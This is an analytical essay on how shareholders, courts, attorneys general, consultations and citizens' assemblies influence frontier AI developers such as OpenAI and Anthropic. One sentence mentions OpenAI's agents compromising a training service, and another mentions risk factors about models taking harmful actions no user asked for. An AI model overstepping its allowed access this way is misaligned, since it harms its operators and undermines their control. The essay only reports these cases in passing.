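Dual-class shares give some owners more votes per share than others. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder keeps 100 Class B shares with ten votes each, and the public buys 900 Class A shares with one vote each. The founder owns 10% of the company but has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 53%. If every other shareholder supports a proposal and the founder opposes it, the proposal fails by 100 votes.

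The founder could still lose control if the company sold more stock. Another 500 Class A shares would leave the founder with 1,000 of 2,400 votes, or 42%. Anthropic's founders have removed this risk. They jointly control a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the vote however many other shares exist (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

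These arrangements are becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The extra votes may have helped by letting founders plan further ahead, or the most promising founders may have been the ones able to demand them. Either way, investors' returns don't measure whether the public was better off.

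Some shareholders have proposed resolutions about AI at annual meetings. In 2024, a proposal at Meta for a report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI won about 17% of the votes cast. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes. If he opposed the proposal, it won at least about 44% of the outside votes cast (17 divided by 39), and probably closer to half, since some outside shareholders don't vote. A similar proposal at Alphabet also failed that year.

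Most such proposals are requests that a board may decline, so even a majority vote would usually have given shareholders only advisory influence. This one was also a request for a report rather than a change to a model. Pressure from public authorities and injured people can cost a company more than pressure from shareholders. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

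Shareholders can also challenge the voting structure. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports a new lawsuit in Delaware's Court of Chancery against a change to Meta's shares meant to preserve Zuckerberg's control. Such a suit protects investors' rights, and a win would give shareholders more power over Meta but would give none to the rest of the public.

### OpenAI's charity and the attorneys general

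OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose mission was to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary and limited investors' profits. First-round investors could make up to 100 times their investment. Any profit above an investor's limit would go to the charity.

The directors of OpenAI's charity had the formal power to overrule anyone in the company. But the staff revolt over Altman's dismissal in 2023 showed that this power is much weaker if the company can't function without the people who support its chief executive.

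In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The charity would have received shares but given up control. Dozens of California nonprofits and foundations asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. In April 2025 an open letter called *Not For Private Gain* asked Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to stop the plan. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI. They argued that the charity's control was worth more to its mission than any payment in exchange.

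Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf and could have gone to court to block the change. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. The company said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general.

The restructuring went through on 28 October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, and the limits on investors' profits disappeared. In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained several commitments:

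- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
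- The company must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

This is one of the clearest cases of public influence over a frontier developer, because OpenAI had announced a plan and then changed it. The nonprofits and letter-writers could only advise, but they appealed to officials who had binding power. The officials changed who controls OpenAI rather than a particular development decision, though the committee's power to halt a release could affect many later decisions.

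The Foundation's independence is the weak point. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they would often be supervising themselves. The Foundation's board chooses its own new members, without a public vote. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had broken the promise to run OpenAI as a charity and had enriched themselves. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring before the trial.

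Musk wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the restructuring and order a payment. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the sum as $150 billion, while The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) says up to $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had come without conditions and that he had once proposed a for-profit structure himself, provided he kept control. They called the suit an attempt by Musk, who owned xAI, to sabotage a competitor.

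On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed his claims, including those against Microsoft. Musk announced an appeal.

The jury answered only the questions about timing, so Musk is right that it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. If he had won, a court order could have removed OpenAI's chief executive, which no public authority has come close to doing. But the court would have been acting at the request of a rival, and none of the remedies he sought would have given the public more say over what OpenAI trains.

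### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep investors' interests from overriding the company's mission. The trust holds one Class T share, which gives it no right to profits but lets it elect most of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. In October 2026, one of the five seats was empty, and the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

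The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It can only elect and remove directors, who can dismiss him. The trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and hope the new ones acted in time.

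*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the trust must at least receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The writer examined the company's charter in early October, when one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board but went several months without one because it had not filled the seat.

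Outsiders have had trouble establishing how anyone could change or abolish the trust. Under the charter that loops examined, the Class T share can become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders consent. But the agreement that governs the trust was not public at the time. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large majorities of stockholders could alter it without the trustees' consent.

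In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Zvi concludes that the founders can overrule the trust meant to supervise Anthropic if employees join them. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters. Zvi also considers the trust well suited to ordinary corporate governance but not to AI safety.

The trustees elect their own successors. They have a duty to consider humanity's long-term benefit, but no citizen or elected body can appoint them, instruct them or vote them out. By the definition used here, a trustee's decision therefore counts as public influence only if the trust is responding to people outside the company. The trust still reduces concentration of control if the trustees are willing to disagree with the founders.

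### What Anthropic's public offering changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

The offering left the founders with more formal power than they had before. According to The Legal 500, the first draft of the prospectus did not include their special share, but a later draft did. Before the offering, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and investors with preferred shares elected a third. Now Founder LLC can normally decide all three seats and most other shareholder votes. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

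The seven founders also hold ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each has about 3.2% of the Class A stock, which carries 1.6% of all votes. With these shares and the special share, the founders have roughly 61% of the votes (7 × 1.6% plus 50.1%) while holding about 22% of the Class A stock.

Any four founders can direct the special share, and each founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the offering and keep a say in it, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes follow those of the other shareholders. The share has no expiry date, but it disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover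 of the board harder.

The public did gain some information. The prospectus lists 88 risk factors, including harmful actions that no user asked the models to take, and a listed company must keep publishing its accounts. Listing also lowers the stake shareholders need to sue over the directors' duty to balance public and private interests. In Delaware, shareholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2% of its shares, while $2 million worth of stock is enough in a listed one. At the offering price, 2% of Anthropic would have cost about $22 billion. Such a suit would still be difficult to win, because the courts give directors wide discretion over the balance.

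Before the listing, the progressive news site Common Dreams published an essay arguing that the offering should be postponed until Congress created a licensing system for frontier AI. The argument starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The law grants this privilege on the assumption that a company can compensate its victims through insurance or other funds. The essay argues that the state must be able to prevent the kind of catastrophe Anthropic warns about, because nobody could pay for it.

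The essay also argues that once pension and index funds own the shares, millions of households stand to lose money if Congress slows AI development, and that Anthropic's long contracts for computing power would make a pause expensive. It cited at least $518 billion in commitments, most of which could not be cancelled. By November the total was about $895 billion, according to The Tech Portal.

The essay concedes that the Securities and Exchange Commission can delay an offering but can't block it on the grounds that the business is dangerous. It proposes that Congress impose a moratorium and then make offerings conditional on a federal licence, as it once did for railroads and utilities. The licence would also cover companies already on the stock market, such as Alphabet and Meta. Congress could therefore still license Anthropic after its listing, which weakens the case for delay. The remaining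 worry is that Congress might never pass a law that hurts so many investors.

Anthropic had signed many of the contracts while still private, and it could probably afford to pause for a while. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fell due within 12 months. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because the company needs rapidly growing revenue to pay for the remaining commitments.

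Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make training and release safe and said that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The founders' votes make the promise to resist business pressure more believable, since shareholders can't remove them for lost profits. But Zvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. The promise to resist political pressure should worry anyone who wants elected bodies to have influence, because a legislature's demand is a form of political pressure.

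### Public stakes in AI companies

Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders have both proposed giving Americans a financial stake in AI companies. In a 2021 essay, Altman suggested an "American Equity Fund", under which the government would tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. Sanders is interested in partial ownership partly because he is concerned about safety and concentrated power.

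A share can carry a claim on profits, a vote on decisions, or both, and a public stake could take any of these forms. Anthropic separates the two in some of its share classes. Its Class N shares, which Amazon and Google hold, have full economic rights and almost no votes. The company has put about 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund in the same non-voting form. Its Class F and Class T shares carry votes but no claim on profits. If the US government bought a tenth of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would receive a tenth of the dividends on that class and about 5% of the votes, and the founders could always outvote it.

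The government has recently tried both forms in other industries. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. It received no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters, but gives the government no right to profits. A similar share in a frontier developer could include a veto over releases or large training runs. It would give whoever is president binding influence, and the public would have to rely on that person to use it well.

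A claim on profits alone may weaken oversight. A government that earns money from a company's growth has a reason not to slow it, and so do citizens who receive an annual payment. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, told Mother Jones that relying on ownership stakes risks "accepting defeat on other forms of regulation". Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an agency that would approve AI releases much as regulators approve drugs, and it could refuse a release without the government owning any stock. Payments to citizens may still be a good way to share the gains from AI, but that aim is separate from oversight.

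### Publicly built models

Cavello prefers "public AI", meaning open models and computing facilities that people can use, inspect and adapt. Cavello also suggests reserving 20% of each data centre's capacity for public purposes. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, proposes federally funded models as a public option alongside private ones. A transparent agency, with public participation, would decide how to train the public models and who may use them. Private developers would then have to match the public models' price, quality and ethical standards to keep their customers.

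Such a programme would give the public direct control over one developer's decisions. Its influence on other developers would depend on how good its model was. In 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with documented training data. Apertus shows that public institutions can build such a model, but it was well behind the frontier. Keeping up with companies that commit hundreds of billions of dollars to computing would require far more money than governments have so far offered for public models. A public model at the frontier would also add a competitor to the race, and its managers would face the same choice between speed and caution.

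Schneier accepts that public AI needs competent and faithful administration. If a president could direct the agency running it without effective checks, control would be at least as concentrated as in a private company. A smaller public programme could still be useful because it would train officials and researchers to understand how developers make decisions, and they could help a regulator judge what companies tell it.

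### What private lawsuits can reach

A private lawsuit works best when a developer has already harmed someone in a way the law recognises. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. A judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files. It made a $450 million payment in August 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which draws on court records. The case made pirating books for training data very expensive, but Anthropic kept its models and could keep training new ones.

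Lawsuits may also have changed safeguards. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company introduced parental controls within weeks. Legislators and regulators were asking about children's safety at the same time, so the suit was probably one of several causes.

Using a lawsuit to prevent a catastrophe is much harder. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a pending case in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. In federal court, plaintiffs must show a concrete injury of their own that has occurred or is imminent. A risk that everyone shares, however serious, fits that rule poorly. Plaintiffs must also identify a law that the developer has broken, and the state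 laws on frontier AI leave enforcement to attorneys general.

Developers can also go to court. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the government's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind. The ruling limited what the executive branch could do to a company that had refused its demands over military use.

Even an unsuccessful suit can force a company to hand over documents that outsiders would not otherwise see. The Musk case made public many of the emails and private notes in which OpenAI's founders discussed money and control. Some dated from 2017, about nine years before the trial.

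## Public consultation by AI companies and governments

In a consultation, a developer or a government asks people what they think, whereas shareholders, litigants and protesters have to press their views on a developer. The organiser decides whom to invite, what to tell them and how to combine their answers. Whoever receives the result may or may not have to act on it.

The outcome of a consultation can depend on who takes part, how they are prepared and how the organiser collects their views. An open invitation mostly attracts people who already care about the subject, so many organisers draw participants at random and balance the group by age, sex and region. Preparation ranges from a page of instructions to days spent with experts. The organiser may count votes, compare opinions before and after a discussion, or ask the group to write recommendations.

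Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) proposed a scale of eight rungs for such exercises. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, organisers try to change the participants instead of learning from them. Arnstein called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because people can hear and speak but can't make anyone act. At placation, citizens may advise, but those in charge keep what she called the "right to judge the legitimacy or feasibility" of the advice. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) applies her phrase to AI companies. The top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens a growing share of the decision, so binding influence begins roughly at partnership. The ladder measures only control, and a group on a low rung may still give better advice than one higher up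 if it is better briefed.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles, known as a constitution. A model produces two responses to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle. Many such choices teach the chatbot which responses to prefer. Anthropic's employees had chosen the principles, and the experiment replaced their list with one from the public.

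For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the adult population by age, gender, income and geography, though not by race. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants had been confused without this filter. This probably excluded a large part of the public, since in March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it, and qualifying required more than that.

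Participants voted on statements about how the AI should behave and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The published average of 34 votes per person seems to be the average per statement, since the total works out to about 38 votes for each of the 1,002 participants.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic, and kept 275. Most of those it removed were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or off topic, but some were proposals that the organisers considered technically impossible. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything.

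### How Polis finds shared statements

The organisers collected the votes with Polis, an open-source program that looks for statements on which people with different opinions agree. It works in four steps:

1. The program turns each person's votes into a row of numbers, such as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass.
2. It places everyone on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together. The technique, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the votes differ most.
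3. It divides the map into groups by k-means clustering. The program chooses a few centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats this until the groups stop changing.
4. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares together. The product is the statement's group-aware consensus, which lies between 0 and 1.

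Suppose ten people vote on four statements, and the program finds a group of six and a group of four:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the common good before individual rights | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 60% | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Put individual liberty before collective welfare | 0 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 40% | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Use a friendly tone | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 60% | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.38 |
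| Admit when an answer is uncertain | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 90% | 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 |

The statements about the common good and a friendly tone have the same overall support, but group B's opposition reduces the common-good statement's score to zero. In practice, Polis adjusts the shares slightly to allow for small numbers of votes, so scores rarely reach exactly 0 or 1.

In the 2023 exercise the program also found two groups, of 708 and 386 people before the organisers removed invalid entries. The organisers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, the score a statement gets if 85% of each group agrees with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because the smaller group could block a statement that the larger one wanted, though a minority too small or scattered to form its own group has no such protection.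 The score also depends on how many groups the program finds. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

Real versions of the first two statements in the table were among those excluded for lack of consensus. The method leaves both sides of such a conflict out of the constitution, without anyone deciding between them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the model had to work out the trade-off when two of the principles they kept conflicted.

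### From the public's statements to a trained model

The organisers chose their cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they did not know how well the training would work with a much longer text. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities.

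Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* calls this small difference the only clear one in its evaluations. Informal comparisons suggested other differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, the public's model explained why scientists believe it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

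Human raters also compared how harmless the models were, but it is unclear which one they found more harmless. The public's model scored 0 and the other scored 22, a barely significant difference, and Huang and colleagues call the measure "harmlessness" in their text but "harmfulness" in their table.

None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both models, which it later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts.

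The experiment did have one known effect on a product. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respect for disability rights to the constitution used to train its Claude 3 models and credited this research. The company itself chose which of the public's ideas to adopt. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. It sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models while writing the document, but its announcement mentions no public process.

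### OpenAI's surveys and Meta's forums

OpenAI's first programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of collecting the public's views on how AI should behave. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not be binding. In January 2024 it created a team, Collective Alignment, to continue the work. It is hard to trace a change in any OpenAI model to one of the ten projects.

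A later survey, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), had a clearer effect. It compared the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible responses to each of several prompts without reading the document, and an AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches participants' views, because the ranking model had learned from data about human preferences.

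The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of them into proposals for its internal reviewers, who accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

Meta has used Deliberative Polling, a method that aims to find out what people would think if they knew more about a subject. The organisers survey a representative sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Meta's forum on chatbots involved 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*.

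In November 2025 the Stanford lab held a similar forum on AI agents with 503 people from India and the United States. Meta took part again, along with Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks but were more open to medical and financial uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring a person to approve the final action. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that civil society groups and academics checked the briefing materials for balance.

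In their published reactions, the companies did not promise to change any product. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. If Cohere already had those priorities, the forum didn't influence it by the counterfactual test, although it may have strengthened the position of staff who supported them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* presents the forum as a way for companies to understand what people expect and as a model for further discussion.

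### Citizens' assemblies

Governments have also consulted randomly selected citizens about AI. In spring 2026, 29 residents of Snohomish County, Washington, studied whether and how their county government should use the technology. They worked for about 40 hours over three weekends, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. A purely random draw of 29 people would leave out a group that makes up 5% of the population about 23% of the time, so the organisers balanced the selection by age, gender, background and place of residence.

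The assembly made 35 recommendations on subjects such as privacy, environmental effects and human oversight. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that council members promised to consider adopting them into law. The council can bind the county's own departments, so the assembly could influence how the county uses AI, but the council has no comparable power over the companies that build the models.

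About 150 citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations in November 2026, after a three-month panel on democratic resilience that covered AI among many other subjects. The Commission has strong powers over frontier models under the AI Act, but it said only that the proposals would inform its work on democratic resilience, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

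| Exercise | Participants | Preparation | Result | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 | Written instructions | A constitution for a test model | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | About 1,000 | Example prompts and responses | Proposed changes to the Model Spec | OpenAI |
| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 | Briefing materials, discussions and expert sessions | Survey results after deliberation | Six companies |
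| Snohomish County assembly, 2026 | 29 | About 40 hours of study and debate | 35 recommendations | County council |
| EU panel on democratic resilience, 2026 | About 150 | Three sessions over three months | 23 recommendations | European Commission |

An event called a dialogue may not involve ordinary citizens. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought more than 3,000 people to Geneva in July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries and representatives of over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Collective Intelligence Project's similarly named Global Dialogues collect answers from thousands of people in more than 70 countries. The project publishes the data, and companies and governments decide whether to use them.

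### Decisions outside the agenda

None of the recipients in the table had to accept what the participants wanted, so all five exercises fall under consultation or placation on Arnstein's ladder. Elected councillors risk losing votes if they ignore an assembly, but a company that ignores a survey faces few consequences unless its customers or employees care about the result.

For frontier AI, what the companies asked about is as important as the lack of a binding result. They asked how a chatbot or agent should treat its users, and the answers can affect a development decision because rules about a model's behaviour are one kind of safeguard. But they did not ask how large the next model should be, how fast to train it or what test result should stop its release, so a company could have adopted every recommendation and still made those decisions alone.

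Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that commercial labs mostly ask for quick comments on narrow questions and seldom involve the public in setting the agenda. Companies may exclude the most contentious questions, deliberately or not, and steer participants towards changes that suit their commercial aims. They can then advertise that they listened to everyone while continuing much as before.

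Companies have practical reasons to keep some decisions off the agenda. OpenAI could not have waited for three weekends of discussion before shutting down the training service that its agents had compromised in July 2026. Sharing some test results widely would also help attackers. These reasons don't apply to rules made in advance. An assembly could spend months considering what level of risk should prevent a release, or who should have to approve a large training run, and the company could apply those rules when a case arose.

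The organisers of these exercises make modest claims for them. Anthropic called its findings "very preliminary" and published its questionable judgment calls so that others could improve on them. The Collective Intelligence Project argues, in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, that written principles let the public contribute to training more easily than older methods do. Both points are fair for a first experiment but less persuasive three years later, now that Anthropic has written a new constitution without a comparable process. The Collective Intelligence Project itself wrote in its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, that "usable leverage remains limited".

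Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, concedes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that many early projects were "nice to have" and had little connection to how companies and governments made their main decisions. He thinks this can change because public anxiety about AI has become a commercial risk. In his view the public should set values and priorities, and experts should work out how to put them into practice.

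Rose also cites Taiwan, where trust in government reportedly rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after the government introduced new ways to consult citizens. This is weak evidence that consultation itself raised trust, because Taiwan also elected a different government in 2016, and its early success against Covid-19 probably raised trust in 2020.

### A right to contest company decisions

Cohen and Suzor want people outside a company to be able to challenge its decisions, even when the company would rather not consult anyone. They say this requires that people can organise, that power is divided among bodies that can check one another, and that the public has information from sources besides the company.

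Their example of successful pressure is robodebt, an Australian government scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Complaints, press coverage, a social media campaign and class actions combined with an ombudsman's investigation, Senate inquiries and eventually a Royal Commission to expose it. However, robodebt had already harmed identifiable people, whereas a challenge to a frontier model would ideally come before anyone was hurt.

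A court or tribunal also needs a standard to apply. Cohen and Suzor accept that letting more groups sue would achieve little without enforceable limits on what companies may do. Legislators could start from California's SB 53 and let qualified public-interest groups, as well as the attorney general, sue a developer for breaking its own safety framework. But a lawsuit would seldom finish before the release it concerned. To affect the release, the law would have to require advance notice and let a judge suspend the release while hearing the case. Developers would reasonably worry that rivals or activists would use such suits to cause delay. The objective criteria that Cohen and Suzor suggest for who may bring a challenge would reduce that risk.

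They also propose protecting people inside companies whose job is to object. The record of voluntary ethics boards supports this proposal. Google dissolved its AI ethics board after employees objected to some of the members. Most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones without consulting the board. A legal mandate and protection against dismissal would make such bodies harder to bypass, though their members would still need the power to delay or refuse some company decisions.

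### Frazier's constitution council

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by frontier developers, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Developers would not have to adopt any of them, but the federal government would award certain AI contracts only to companies whose models followed one of the three.

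The council would hold delegated power on Arnstein's ladder, at least over models sold to the government, because no company or official could overrule its choice. The proposal would also give citizens more time to learn than any of the exercises in the table. Frazier expects few developers to give up federal contracts, and he thinks other large customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard.

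The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt that. Anthropic accepted a ban on federal use of its models rather than drop its limits on military use, and by November it had raised a record sum from investors. A developer could also supply the government with a separate model. Anthropic already has models for specialised uses, and Claude's current constitution covers only the general-access ones.

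The council would depend heavily on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. Under Frazier's plan, the centre would help prepare the members' training, analyse the candidate constitutions and call for a review when AI capabilities changed. A president who controlled the centre could influence what the council learned and when it met, even though the centre would not choose the constitutions. An independent secretariat that drew on evidence from several sources would make this harder.

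Enforcement would also be difficult, because officials awarding a contract would have to establish that a model followed its constitution in practice, and Huang and colleagues had no measure of this. Two developers could adopt the same text and produce models that resolved conflicts within it differently. Even with a reliable test, the council would govern only how a model behaves. A developer with an approved constitution could still train the largest model it could afford and release it whenever it liked.

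## How concentrated control weakens public influence

Laws, elections, permits and lawsuits all give the public some influence over frontier AI developers, and concentrated control can weaken that influence without abolishing any of them. Stead and Hobbs divide extreme concentration of power into three components: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to disempower most people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They were describing a possible worldwide catastrophe, but the same components help classify smaller ways in which public influence may be weakening now.

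| Component | Mechanism | Condition of influence it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition of power | Money buys political power, which protects the money | Channel |
| Disempowerment | Companies keep models and decisions secret | Information |
| Disempowerment | AI development moves faster than legislation | Time |
| Entrenchment | Governments depend on a few suppliers | Leverage |
| Entrenchment | AI replaces human labour | Leverage |

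Stead and Hobbs themselves list technological dependency and the redundancy of human workers under entrenchment. Where to place the other three is a matter of judgement. For example, money can be used to entrench power as well as to acquire it.

### Money that buys political protection

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, the economist Zingales (2017) describes a "Medici vicious circle", in which companies use money to get political power and use that power to make more money. He argues that market power increases both a company's ability to influence politics and its need to do so.

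A company's ability to influence officials doesn't depend only on donations. An official who hopes for a well-paid job later has a reason to please a company that will still be there to offer one, even if the company hasn't spent anything yet. Zingales gives the example of the financial crisis, when an implied job offer from Citigroup was worth little because the bank might not have survived, while JPMorgan Chase looked likely to survive.

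The more a company could lose from a rule, the more reason it has to lobby against it. If a proposed rule would cost a dominant developer $10 billion and a small one $100 million, lobbying that lowers the rule's chance of adoption by one percentage point is worth $100 million to the dominant developer and $1 million to the small one. The dominant developer can therefore justify campaigns that would cost the small one more than they would save it.

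Zingales gives the example of the East India Company, which received a 15-year trading monopoly in 1600. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's stockholders bought enough of the rival's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million in exchange for a renewed monopoly. It kept at least part of its monopoly until 1833 by lobbying and paying bribes.

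AI companies and their executives put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterms. Bertoldi and Buti (2026), in *Big Tech Is Turning American Capitalism Into a Sovereign Power*, note that technology executives sat with G7 leaders at their summit in Evian and were treated as peers. ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026) reports that they included executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Such access gives a few companies a second way to influence governments that most citizens lack, though it doesn't close the legislature to anyone else.

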